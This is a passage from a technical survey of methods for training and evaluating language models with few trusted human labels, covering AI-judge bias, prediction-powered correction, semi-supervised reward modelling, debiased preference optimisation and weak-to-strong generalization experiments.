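The harm appeared in pairs with a smaller but real difference in quality. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one cited sources and either omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators independently preferred the other, complete answer in 91 pairs. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer every time, so there was no bias to remove. At the fourth level of strictness, which tells the judge to put correctness first, Claude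 chose it 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%. At the strictest level, Claude and DeepSeek chose it 11% to 15% of the time and GPT-5.5 2%.

Almost all the lost verdicts became ties, but these ties don't show that the judges recognised close calls. At the fourth level, people also considered the pair tied in only 12% of Claude's ties and 15% of DeepSeek's, compared with 9% of all pairs in the set. The collapse at the strictest level is less surprising because that prompt calls for ties, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a stress test. The losses at the fourth level are more worrying because developers commonly use similar instructions. On a second set of 50 pairs, built from questions about financial reports, DeepSeek chose the better answer only 46% of the time at the fourth level.

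A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss. The judge first turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. It then compares the two records. The three judges chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time and never chose the worse one. The procedure costs five to six times as much as a single verdict, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Because the first step records missing support, it may already do part of the judging, and the method might work less well for differences in quality that the record doesn't cover.

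For a developer with trusted labels, the better prompt is the one whose verdicts correlate most closely with those labels, even if it has more bias. If a judge overrates answers with citations, PPI removes the effect on the average. But if it calls nearly every pair a tie, its verdicts hardly vary, and no correction can recover the differences it missed. Bias matters more when there are no trusted labels or when the verdicts will train a model directly, and the two-step procedure may then be worth using.

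### Judging research quality

Some judgments are so difficult that the proxy provides almost no information. On the 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in TASTE, the best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often experts would prefer proposals from a new research model to those from an old one. If each model wins about half the time and the judge errs equally often in both directions, 60% agreement means a correlation of 0.2. The efficiency factor is then

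$$\frac{1}{1-0.2^2} \approx 1.04$$

so with unlimited verdicts from the judge, 100 expert labels are worth 104. With only 92 pairs, the agreement rate itself is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Even at 70% agreement, the factor would be only 1.2.

The developer also has to estimate how much weight to give the judge, which reduces the saving further. With 92 trusted labels, Mani and colleagues' formula gives a variance only about 3% lower than with human labels alone.

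A better judge would help, but the disagreement among experts limits how much. Under the same assumptions, a proxy that matched the labels 77% of the time, the estimated rate for humans, would have a correlation of 0.54 and a factor of 1.4. Most decisions about research are also closer calls than these 92 pairs, and both the judge and the expert labels are probably less reliable on close calls.

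## Experiments on training with few human preference labels

A corrected training signal uses human labels to measure how the proxy errs. Self-training, the oldest way to train with few labels, does not measure this. The model learns from the trusted labels, then labels the remaining data itself and learns from those labels too.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied this to reward models. Their method, SSRM, runs in a loop:

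1. Train the reward model on the pairs with trusted labels.
2. Have it predict the better answer in every other pair.
3. Keep the pairs on which its confidence is at least 80%, and treat those predictions as correct.
4. Train it again on these pairs together with the trusted ones, and return to step 2.

They tested SSRM on a collection of about 700,000 pairs, hiding most of the labels. The scores are average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer:

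| Model | Trusted labels | Before self-training | After three rounds | Trained on all the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap for Gemma and 88% for Llama. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model and improved from 58.0% to 70.1% without any new trusted labels. Self-training also made Gemma's labels better training data. When He and colleagues used them to train another model with DPO, that model scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 when they used Gemma's labels from before self-training.

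These trusted samples are small only relative to the whole collection. At $5 per comparison, 43,750 labels would cost about $219,000.

### How confident errors reinforce themselves

Self-training adds no information about what people prefer. It extends patterns from the trusted pairs to the other pairs, whether or not the patterns are right.

Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer answers tend to win, because people chose the longer answer in 85% of 1,000 trusted pairs. It is 85% confident in every longer answer, which is above the threshold, so it labels the longer answer as the winner in all 4,000 unlabelled pairs, and 600 of those labels are wrong. In the combined data the longer answer wins 4,850 times out of 5,000, so retraining raises the model's confidence to 97%, although nobody has expressed a stronger preference for length. In a model that also weighs other features,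 the inflated preference for length can outweigh good evidence for a shorter answer.

The threshold removes only low-confidence predictions, so it doesn't catch these errors. He et al. acknowledge that a weak starting model can propagate its errors, and rely on the threshold to limit the damage. Trusted labels on a random sample of the confident pairs would reveal the 15% error rate, but the method doesn't collect them.

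Their results may contain an example. One RewardBench category, Chat Hard, tends to favour shorter answers, while the ordinary Chat category favours longer ones. PairRM's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 53% to 43% over three rounds of self-training. Gemma's was 36% before and after, well below chance, but self-training didn't cause the low score, since training on all the true labels gave only 37.5%. Llama's rose from 41% to 59%. A larger model may therefore avoid the problem, but a developer would need trusted labels on the difficult cases to find out.

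### Pseudo-labels for single answers

Developers have many more single answers than comparisons, because they collect examples of good answers for ordinary fine-tuning. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, turn those answers into preference data. Their method, SSPO, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the model in training. The trusted pairs provide the scores of known winners and known losers. SSPO fits a smooth distribution to each group and chooses the threshold $\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest answers:

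$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_\delta \big[\,q\,\hat P(\text{winner scores below } \delta) + (1-q)\,\hat P(\text{loser scores above } \delta)\,\big]$$

where *q* is the assumed share of winners, normally one half. A single answer above the threshold counts as a winner and one below it as a loser. Training starts with all the weight on the trusted pairs and gradually shifts it to the single answers. SSPO keeps updating the threshold as the scores change.

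Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separates all the winners from all the losers with high probability if the two distributions of scores are far enough apart. Real scores may not meet that condition. Comparisons show only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, but a single threshold is applied to answers to different prompts. A poor answer to an easy question can have a higher probability than a good answer to a hard one.

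The main tests used 611 or 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback, or 1% and 10% of the dataset, plus 20,786 single answers from UltraChat. The measure was the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model:

| Model | Trusted pairs | SSPO | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 611 | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6,113 | 30.0% | 19.1% |
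| Llama 3 8B | 611 | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6,113 | 20.7% | 16.7% |

With Mistral, SSPO did better with 611 pairs than any other method did with 6,113. With Llama and 611 pairs, it only matched SSRM. SSPO and ordinary DPO scored almost the same on MT-Bench.

The single answers may have helped for reasons unrelated to the threshold. SSPO had more text to learn from than DPO and several of the other methods, which learned only from the pairs. In one example, UltraChat contained a detailed guide to sewing on a button, and the SSPO model gave a similar step-by-step answer where another model gave two sentences. SSPO could have improved by copying good answers like this one, without identifying which answers people prefer. The results also depended only moderately on how heavily SSPO weighted supposed winners and losers. With *q* set to values between 0.1 and 0.9, Mistral's win rate ranged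 from 25.6% to 30.0%, always well above the best alternative.

A small test raises the same doubt. GPT-2 had to learn to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. When half of the 10 trusted pairs had the winner and loser swapped, the labels carried no information about which word was better. SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy, while the other methods scored below 60%. Something other than the labels must have favoured short words, perhaps the probabilities GPT-2 gave them before training. With 100 pairs and half the labels swapped, SSPO's accuracy fell to 56.3%.

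UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the main experiment tests how few trusted labels SSPO needs, but not how well it works when human labelers disagree.

### Debiased DPO and DIPO

Xia and colleagues compared correction with pooling. They took datasets of labelled pairs, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and then restored the true labels on a random 20% of the pairs. The sentiment task, in which a model completes film reviews positively, starts from 25,000 reviews. With one pair per review, this gives 5,000 pairs with trusted labels and 20,000 with only simulated AI labels. The other tasks were summarizing forum posts and answering single questions.

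The pooled baseline is ordinary DPO on all the data, with every label counted equally. The upper benchmark is DPO on the original labels before any flips. The models were small, with 125 million parameters for sentiment and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. The table gives win rates against the starting model for sentiment and against reference answers for the rest, with nearly deterministic outputs for the last three rows:

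| Task | Pooled DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summarization | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, with a real weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

In the last row, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the abundant labels and a 30-billion-parameter one supplied the trusted labels. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs, close to the 60% in the other tests, but the correction closed much less of the gap.

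Random flips are easier to correct than a real judge's errors. If 90% of people prefer answer A, flipping 40% of the labels at random leaves A ahead with 58%. The better answer keeps a smaller lead in every pair, whereas a judge that favours long answers can put the worse answer ahead in some pairs. Smaller leads also make DPO change the model too little, which a developer might partly fix by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xia and colleagues used default settings for every method, so some of the advantage over pooling may come from those settings.

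The tests with random flips didn't include a model trained on the trusted labels alone, which would have been a strong competitor. The AI labels were right 60% of the time, as were those of the best judge in TASTE, whose efficiency factor was at most about 1.04. With that limit, 5,000 trusted labels plus unlimited AI labels would be worth at most about 5,200 trusted labels. The limit is for averaging, and training is more complicated, but debiased DPO may have done well mainly because it kept the flipped labels from outweighing the trusted ones. The tests therefore show that correction beats pooling, but not whether adding the AI labels was better than using the trusted labels alone.

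DIPO, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, made smaller gains. Identity preference optimization (IPO), the uncorrected method it builds on, was the pooled baseline:

| Task | Pooled IPO | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 79.9% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
| Summarization | 66.2% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |

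DIPO closed between 29% and 46% of the gap in these tests. Sampled IPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and makes no correction, beat it on summarization. DIPO+ gives the human labels extra weight and did better on all three tasks, which fits the suspicion that those labels contain most of the useful information. The trusted "human" labels actually came from GPT-4o mini for sentiment and from a small Qwen model for the other two tasks. The same Qwen model also graded the results, which favours methods that follow its labels closely.

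### ABC-Align and PP-SSL

Frankel and colleagues included the missing baseline in a comparison of four ways of training on the same data: using trusted labels alone, pooling trusted and unreliable labels, ABC-Align (which accepts some bias), and PP-SSL (Shoham and colleagues' unbiased method).

Their main experiment trained a reward model on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs, with 2,000 held out for testing. The model was Llama 3.2 3B with only the final layer trained. The trusted sample was 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pairs. A simulated teacher labelled the rest by flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the true labels.

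In the hardest setting, with about 780 trusted labels and 20% of the teacher's labels flipped, ABC-Align chose the right answer in 77% of held-out pairs. PP-SSL reached 70%, and training on trusted labels alone reached 64%. ABC-Align was the most accurate in all nine settings, with pooling and PP-SSL usually 3 to 7 points behind. With 5% of the teacher's labels flipped, ABC-Align with 780 trusted labels did better than training on 7,800 trusted labels alone.

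The order was the same on RewardBench, and when they trained all of Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In these tests the teacher flipped 10% of labels:

| Test | Trusted share | Trusted labels alone | Pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on RewardBench | 5% | 61.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| DPO on held-out pairs | 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
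| DPO on held-out pairs | 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

The DPO figures measure how often the trained model's implied reward is higher for the better of two existing answers, not whether the model writes better answers itself.

The mathematics experiment did test the model's own answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote eight solutions to each grade-school problem. A program checked the final answers for a small share of the problems, and a noisy reward model scored the solutions to the rest. With 5% of problems checked, ABC-Align's model solved 72.1% of the test problems, and with 30% checked it solved 75.2%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and both pooling and using trusted labels alone scored lower still. A developer who has the answers can easily check every problem, so this experiment matters mainly as a model for tasks where checking is expensive.

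A further test suggests that ABC-Align outperforms PP-SSL partly because it allows bias and partly because its automatic weights are better. With 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align reached 68% and PP-SSL 64%. When Frankel and colleagues replaced both automatic rules with fixed weights, the best mixture that allowed bias reached about 69%, and the best that didn't reached about 67%. Allowing bias therefore added about 2 points, and PP-SSL lost about 3 more because its automatic weights were poor.

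The 68% in this test is hard to explain. It is far below the 77% in the hardest setting of the main experiment, even though that setting had a fifth as many trusted labels and twice as many flips. The training set-ups may have differed, but the paper doesn't say how.

Pooling also did worse than it should have. In the hardest setting, the pooled data contained about 62,500 correct labels and 15,500 wrong ones. The errors were random, and the final layer has only about 3,000 weights, so most of the errors should have averaged out without changing the order of most answers. But pooling scored no higher than 70%, while ABC-Align reached 77% with the same pseudo-labels. This could be partly because the training settings suited one method better than the other.

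### A teacher that agrees with people only by chance

Frankel and colleagues also replaced the simulated teacher with real models, whose disagreements with the trusted labels were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. With 5% trusted labels, training on those alone gave 66% accuracy:

| Teacher | Agreement with trusted labels | Pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
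| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained final layer | 50% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The first three rows are the paper's best evidence on systematic bias, but the last row casts doubt on what they measure. An untrained final layer produces arbitrary scores, so its labels should contain no information about which answer people prefer. Pooling them with the trusted labels hurt performance, as expected, and PP-SSL matched the result for trusted labels alone, but ABC-Align gained 5 points.

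Frankel and colleagues explain that the method shifts weight back to the trusted labels when the teacher is poor. That explains why a poor teacher did no harm, but not the difference from 66%, the score expected if the method ignored the teacher completely. The choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain all of that difference, since 2,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 2 points, but variation between training runs could add to the error. ABC-Align did better with the 74% teacher than with the 82% one, which suggests that differences of a couple of points mean little.

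The likeliest cause is regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely. The trusted sample had about 3,900 pairs, and a layer with about 3,000 weights can fit almost any set of labels on that many pairs, including wrong ones. Useless pseudo-labels can hold it back. If they favour each answer half the time, their average loss on a pair with score difference *m* is

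$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)\;\approx\;\log 2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

This is a penalty on large score differences, much like the penalties developers add on purpose. An untrained layer's labels aren't quite random, because it gives similar pairs similar labels. They therefore also pull the model in an arbitrary direction, which would explain why pooling did so badly.

The extra pairs could also help without their labels. The gradient for each pair combines the model's predicted probability, the label and the features of the two answers. More pairs give a better estimate of the part that doesn't depend on the label. PP-SSL gained nothing from the same pairs, although its poorly chosen weights may have prevented it from using them.

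A less likely explanation is that the teacher was informative. A teacher could average 50% accuracy by being right about 90% of one kind of pair and 10% of another. But ABC-Align uses the same weights for every pair at a given step, so it would have difficulty relying on the teacher for one kind and discounting it for the other.

The baselines had the same optimiser, step size and number of updates, but they weren't necessarily equally regularised. If the length of training depended on the unlabelled pairs, the model would see each of the 780 trusted pairs in the hardest setting about 25 times. Training on those pairs alone for that long risks overfitting, and Frankel and colleagues don't describe tuning penalties or stopping times separately for each method. Two further runs would help test whether this matters, one of ABC-Align with coin tosses as pseudo-labels and one on trusted labels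 alone with a well-chosen penalty. If the run on trusted labels alone also reached 71%, ABC-Align's gain with its two best teachers would shrink from 10 and 12 points to 5 and 7.

### Sending selected comparisons to people

Another approach is to choose which comparisons people label and leave the rest to an AI judge. Frankel and colleagues cite two methods of this kind, *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) and *RLTHF* (2025).

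Suppose a judge is confident about 80% of pairs and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the others. The judge alone then labels 88% of all pairs correctly. Having people label a random fifth of the pairs raises this to about 90%, while having them label the fifth on which the judge is unsure raises it to 96%. Routing the unsure pairs to people therefore produces a cleaner dataset for the same money.

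But the remaining errors are all on pairs where the judge was confident, and the human labels contain no examples of them. If the judge is confidently wrong about long answers, the developer can't discover this from the human labels, and the trained model will learn the same error, as in self-training. Sending even a small random share of the confident pairs to people would reveal the problem. If the developer also records each pair's chance of selection, they can use the weighting from active inference to compute an unbiased correction from the same labels.

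### Correction and pooling at equal cost

Each of the experiments on debiased DPO, DIPO and ABC-Align compares correction with pooling, using the same trusted labels and pseudo-labelled pairs for both. The SSRM and SSPO experiments don't make that comparison, because neither method measures the error of its pseudo-labels.

The methods used similar but not identical amounts of compute. ABC-Align processes each trusted pair twice, once with the human label and once with the teacher's. Frankel and colleagues note that this adds almost no compute when unlabelled pairs greatly outnumber trusted ones. In their DPO runs, however, each step used 8 trusted pairs and 32 others, so ABC-Align processed 48 examples per step, 20% more than the 40 that pooling would process.

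None of these experiments holds the total budget fixed while varying the mix of human and AI labels. At $5 for a human label and 1 cent for an AI label, $5,000 pays for 1,000 human labels, or for 900 human labels and 50,000 AI labels. A developer deciding whether to use an AI judge needs to compare a well-regularised model trained on the 1,000 human labels with a corrected model trained on the mixed set.

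## Experiments on strong models trained with weak labels

The experiments on reward models mixed a small set of trusted labels with many cheap ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead trained strong models only on labels from a weaker model. They wanted to know whether a strong model would copy the weak model's mistakes or become more accurate than its training labels. They called the second outcome *weak-to-strong generalization*. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

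The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on true labels, and have it label a second set of items.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student closes:

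$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to label science questions for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The teacher was 64.7% accurate, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, a PGR of 46%.

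The student never trains on a trusted label, so any correction has to come from what it has already learned, mostly in pretraining. PPI, by contrast, corrects a proxy by measuring its errors on trusted items.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets in yes-or-no form, chess puzzles, and the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models:

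| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra fine-tuning on the text of the answers |

Reward modelling had the poorest results, although it is the closest of the three to how developers align models in practice.

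The *confidence loss* adds the student's own opinion to the training target. Let $f_w$ be the probability of "yes" according to the teacher and $f$ the probability according to the student. The target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) > t]$$

where the second term is 1 if the student's probability exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is usually one half. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 20%. With a threshold of one half, the target is 45% instead of 90%, so the student can fit it without changing its answer.

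With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was not much stronger than the teacher. Like self-training, the method reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are right. When Lang, Huang and Li tried it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the student was less accurate than GPT-2, with a PGR of −11%.

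In chess, plain training worked badly when the student was much larger than the weak model, so Burns and colleagues tried *bootstrapping*, in which the weak model labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for the next. This raised the PGR in chess, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward models, they first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the prompts and answers, without showing it which answer people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training.

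### Which mistakes a student copies

A sufficiently flexible student with unlimited weak labels would learn to copy its teacher exactly, so the PGR would be zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the usual explanations for why this doesn't happen into three groups: the student can represent more than the teacher, developers regularise it differently, or they stop training before it learns the teacher's errors.

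The kind of error also matters. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it could reproduce them only by getting other examples wrong. Suppose a teacher mislabels one film review but correctly labels nine close paraphrases of it. A student that treats paraphrases alike has to give all ten the same label, so it fits the training data best by contradicting the teacher on the mislabeled review.

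Their example shows how much the results depend on the student. The teacher labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, learning nothing else, but one that starts from a representation of whole sentences does better than the teacher's rules, including on reviews that contain neither word.

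The theory gives less reason to expect the student to correct a judge that overrates long answers. The nearest neighbours of a wrongly labelled long answer are often other long answers with the same error, so the student can copy the error without conflicting with nearby labels. The bounds also assume that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the items it labels in each class.

For a student that trains only a linear layer on fixed features, there is an exact formula. Split the teacher's error *e* into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. With unlimited weak labels and squared error as the measure, the student inherits the first part and filters out the second. The improvement over the teacher is

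$$\text{teacher's error} - \text{student's error} = \lVert e_\perp\rVert^2 - A$$

where *A* is the error the student would have if it trained on unlimited true labels. Suppose the teacher's mean squared error is 5 and *A* is 2. If 4 of the 5 lie in the part that the student filters out, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If only 1 does, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use this formula to show that a teacher's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value for a particular student.

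In a simplified model of regression, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as data grows, but only if the teacher was not already optimally tuned. Some of what a student corrects may therefore be noise that better tuning of the teacher would have avoided.

More weak labels can help or hurt. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained a student on artificial data with three amounts of weak labels. With 75 labels, the student memorised them and stayed about as accurate as its teacher. With 2,000, it became more accurate. With 20,000, it improved at first, then got worse as training continued.

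Burns and colleagues saw the same late decline in reward modelling when the student was much stronger than the teacher, sometimes well before the student had seen all the data once. But on language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to do so. This may not hold for human supervisors. Language models are pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes much more easily than the mistakes of a smaller model. The students' pretraining data also probably included text about many of the tasks, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

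### When the student and the teacher are both biased

Suppose a developer wants answers in a particular style. The strong model is 90% accurate but uses that style only 30% of the time. A weak model always uses it but is only 60% accurate. Training the strong model on the weak model's answers teaches it both the style and the mistakes.

In *label refinement*, the developer instead shows the strong model some of the weak answers as examples and asks it to write new ones, which become the training data. The new answers keep the strong model's accuracy, but some also keep its old style, so perhaps 80% have the right style.

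In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, neither weak-label training nor refinement converges on the right answer as the data grow. They treat the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as styles or personas. The strong model answers well within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions. The weak model has learned better proportions but answers less well. Weak-label training combines these two biased sources, and refinement leaves some weight on the wrong concepts.

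They also describe a procedure that does converge. It identifies the concepts in each source separately, matches them, and then takes the proportions from the weak model and the answers from the strong one. In the example, the developer would sort the strong model's own answers by style, find the group most similar to the weak answers, and train on that group. The procedure works only if the concepts are distinct enough to match and the strong model already answers correctly within the right concept.

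In a small test, Somerstep and colleagues taught GPT-4o mini a persona using answers from four weaker models, and the results were as predicted. Training directly on those answers made the model less accurate, refinement transferred the persona only partly, and the matching procedure transferred it without losing accuracy. They warn that the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where answers are hard to sort by concept. The proof also doesn't show that weak-label training always fails, since other researchers have proved that it works under different assumptions.

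### Trusted labels outside the training data

The student in Burns and colleagues' experiment trains without trusted labels, but the researchers needed them at almost every other stage. They trained the teacher on true labels and needed more to compute the PGR. They also checked their methods against true labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

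True labels would also have helped Burns and colleagues decide when to stop training. On language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. In reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. They call using true labels this way "cheating", because their set-up assumes that true labels are unavailable.

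A developer could legitimately use a small trusted sample to choose when to stop training, but the sample might be too small to find the best point. If the gap between teacher and ceiling were 28.7 points, as in the GPT-2 example, 15 points of PGR would be 4.3 points of accuracy. If two versions of the student gave different answers on 10% of items, 200 trusted labels would measure the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the developer could barely detect the gain. Comparing many versions would increase the risk of choosing the wrong one by chance.

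True labels were even more useful after the model had trained on weak labels. Burns and colleagues froze the student's internal representation and trained a linear classifier on it with true labels. The classifier was 72% accurate with the original model and 78% accurate with a model that had first trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82% accuracy. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract, even though the labels were often wrong.

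### Dividing a budget between weak and good labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) held the labelling budget fixed and varied the mix of weak and good labels, a comparison missing from the experiments on reward models. Their main setting assigned notional prices of $1 to a good label and 10 cents to a weak one. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the weak labels. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained on these first and then on a separate set of good labels. The budget included the labels used to decide when to stop each stage.

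The table shows the best mix at four budgets, averaged over three language tasks. The last column is for a version that also puts two weakly labelled examples in every prompt:

| Budget | Share of labels that are weak | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

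With a small budget, the developer can't buy enough good labels to teach the task, so weak ones are better. With a large budget, any money spent on weak labels would be better spent on good ones. In between, weak labels teach the student most of the task, and good labels then improve it more per dollar than more weak labels would. The 90% in the second row is a share of labels. The money is split roughly evenly, buying about 135 good labels and 1,200 weak ones.

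The boundaries are approximate. With a budget of $1,024, buying only good labels was already best over five tasks, but including some weak labels was still better over the three tasks in the table. Changing the price of weak labels barely changed the overall pattern.

Mallen and Belrose also tried giving good labels to the items the student was least certain about after the first stage. At $257 this reached 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the variation between runs. The confidence loss from the original experiment didn't help at any of these budgets.

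Larger models needed fewer good labels. On the MMLU questions, 256 to 1,024 good labels elicited most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do the same for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though it may have had other advantages, such as earlier training on similar questions. When a model is already this capable at a task, buying thousands of weak labels may be a waste of money.

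The budgets leave out the 8,000 true labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the weak teacher, which would cost $8,000 at their own prices. Omitting this cost is reasonable if the teacher represents cheap human workers, but a developer who had to train a weak model this way would do better to give the labels to the student. Mallen and Belrose also didn't test a PPI-style correction of the training signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether good labels help more as a second stage of training or as a measure of the teacher's errors.

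### Choosing which weak labels to use

Trusted labels from one task can help a developer decide which weak labels to believe on another. Lang, Huang and Li train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using true labels from ARC, a set of school science questions. On a new task, they use the student's own answer if it predicts with at least 80% confidence that it knows the answer. Otherwise they use the weak label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

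These are the accuracies with GPT-2 as the teacher and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student:

| Task | Teacher | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

The selective method's PGR was 65%, 15% and 35% on the three tasks. With a stronger teacher it rose to 71%, 41% and 45%. Most of the gain came from predicting what the student knows. Without that step, accuracy on CosmosQA with the stronger teacher fell from 83.9% to 81.4%, the same as with plain training.

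The predictor transferred well only to similar tasks. On SciQ, it ranked a question the student could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time, nearly as often as a predictor trained on SciQ itself. On grade-school maths problems, it did so only 48% of the time, no better than chance. A developer who relied on it for maths would be replacing weak labels with the student's guesses.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used true labels from MMLU to train a small network that uses the teacher's internal state after each answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. They applied the network to five other multiple-choice benchmarks and kept only the weak labels with the highest scores. With a Qwen teacher that was 53% accurate on average, 98% of the labels they kept were correct.

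Training on the filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on the same number of true labels in five of eight teacher-student pairings, better in one and worse in two. On competition maths problems, filtering raised a student's score from 19.6% to 22.0%, close to the 22.9% it reached with true labels. The filter worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

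These results also show that PGR can be high even when the weak labels teach the student little. One teacher was 43.1% accurate, while its student, OLMo 2 13B, scored 73.8% without any training on the task. The ceiling was 81.2%, so the untrained student already had a PGR of 81%. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised its accuracy to only 74.7% and its PGR to 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's accuracy to the ceiling. On that scale, training on unfiltered labels closed 12% of the gap, and training on filtered labels closed 96%.

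### Methods that AI agents devised

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student had 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

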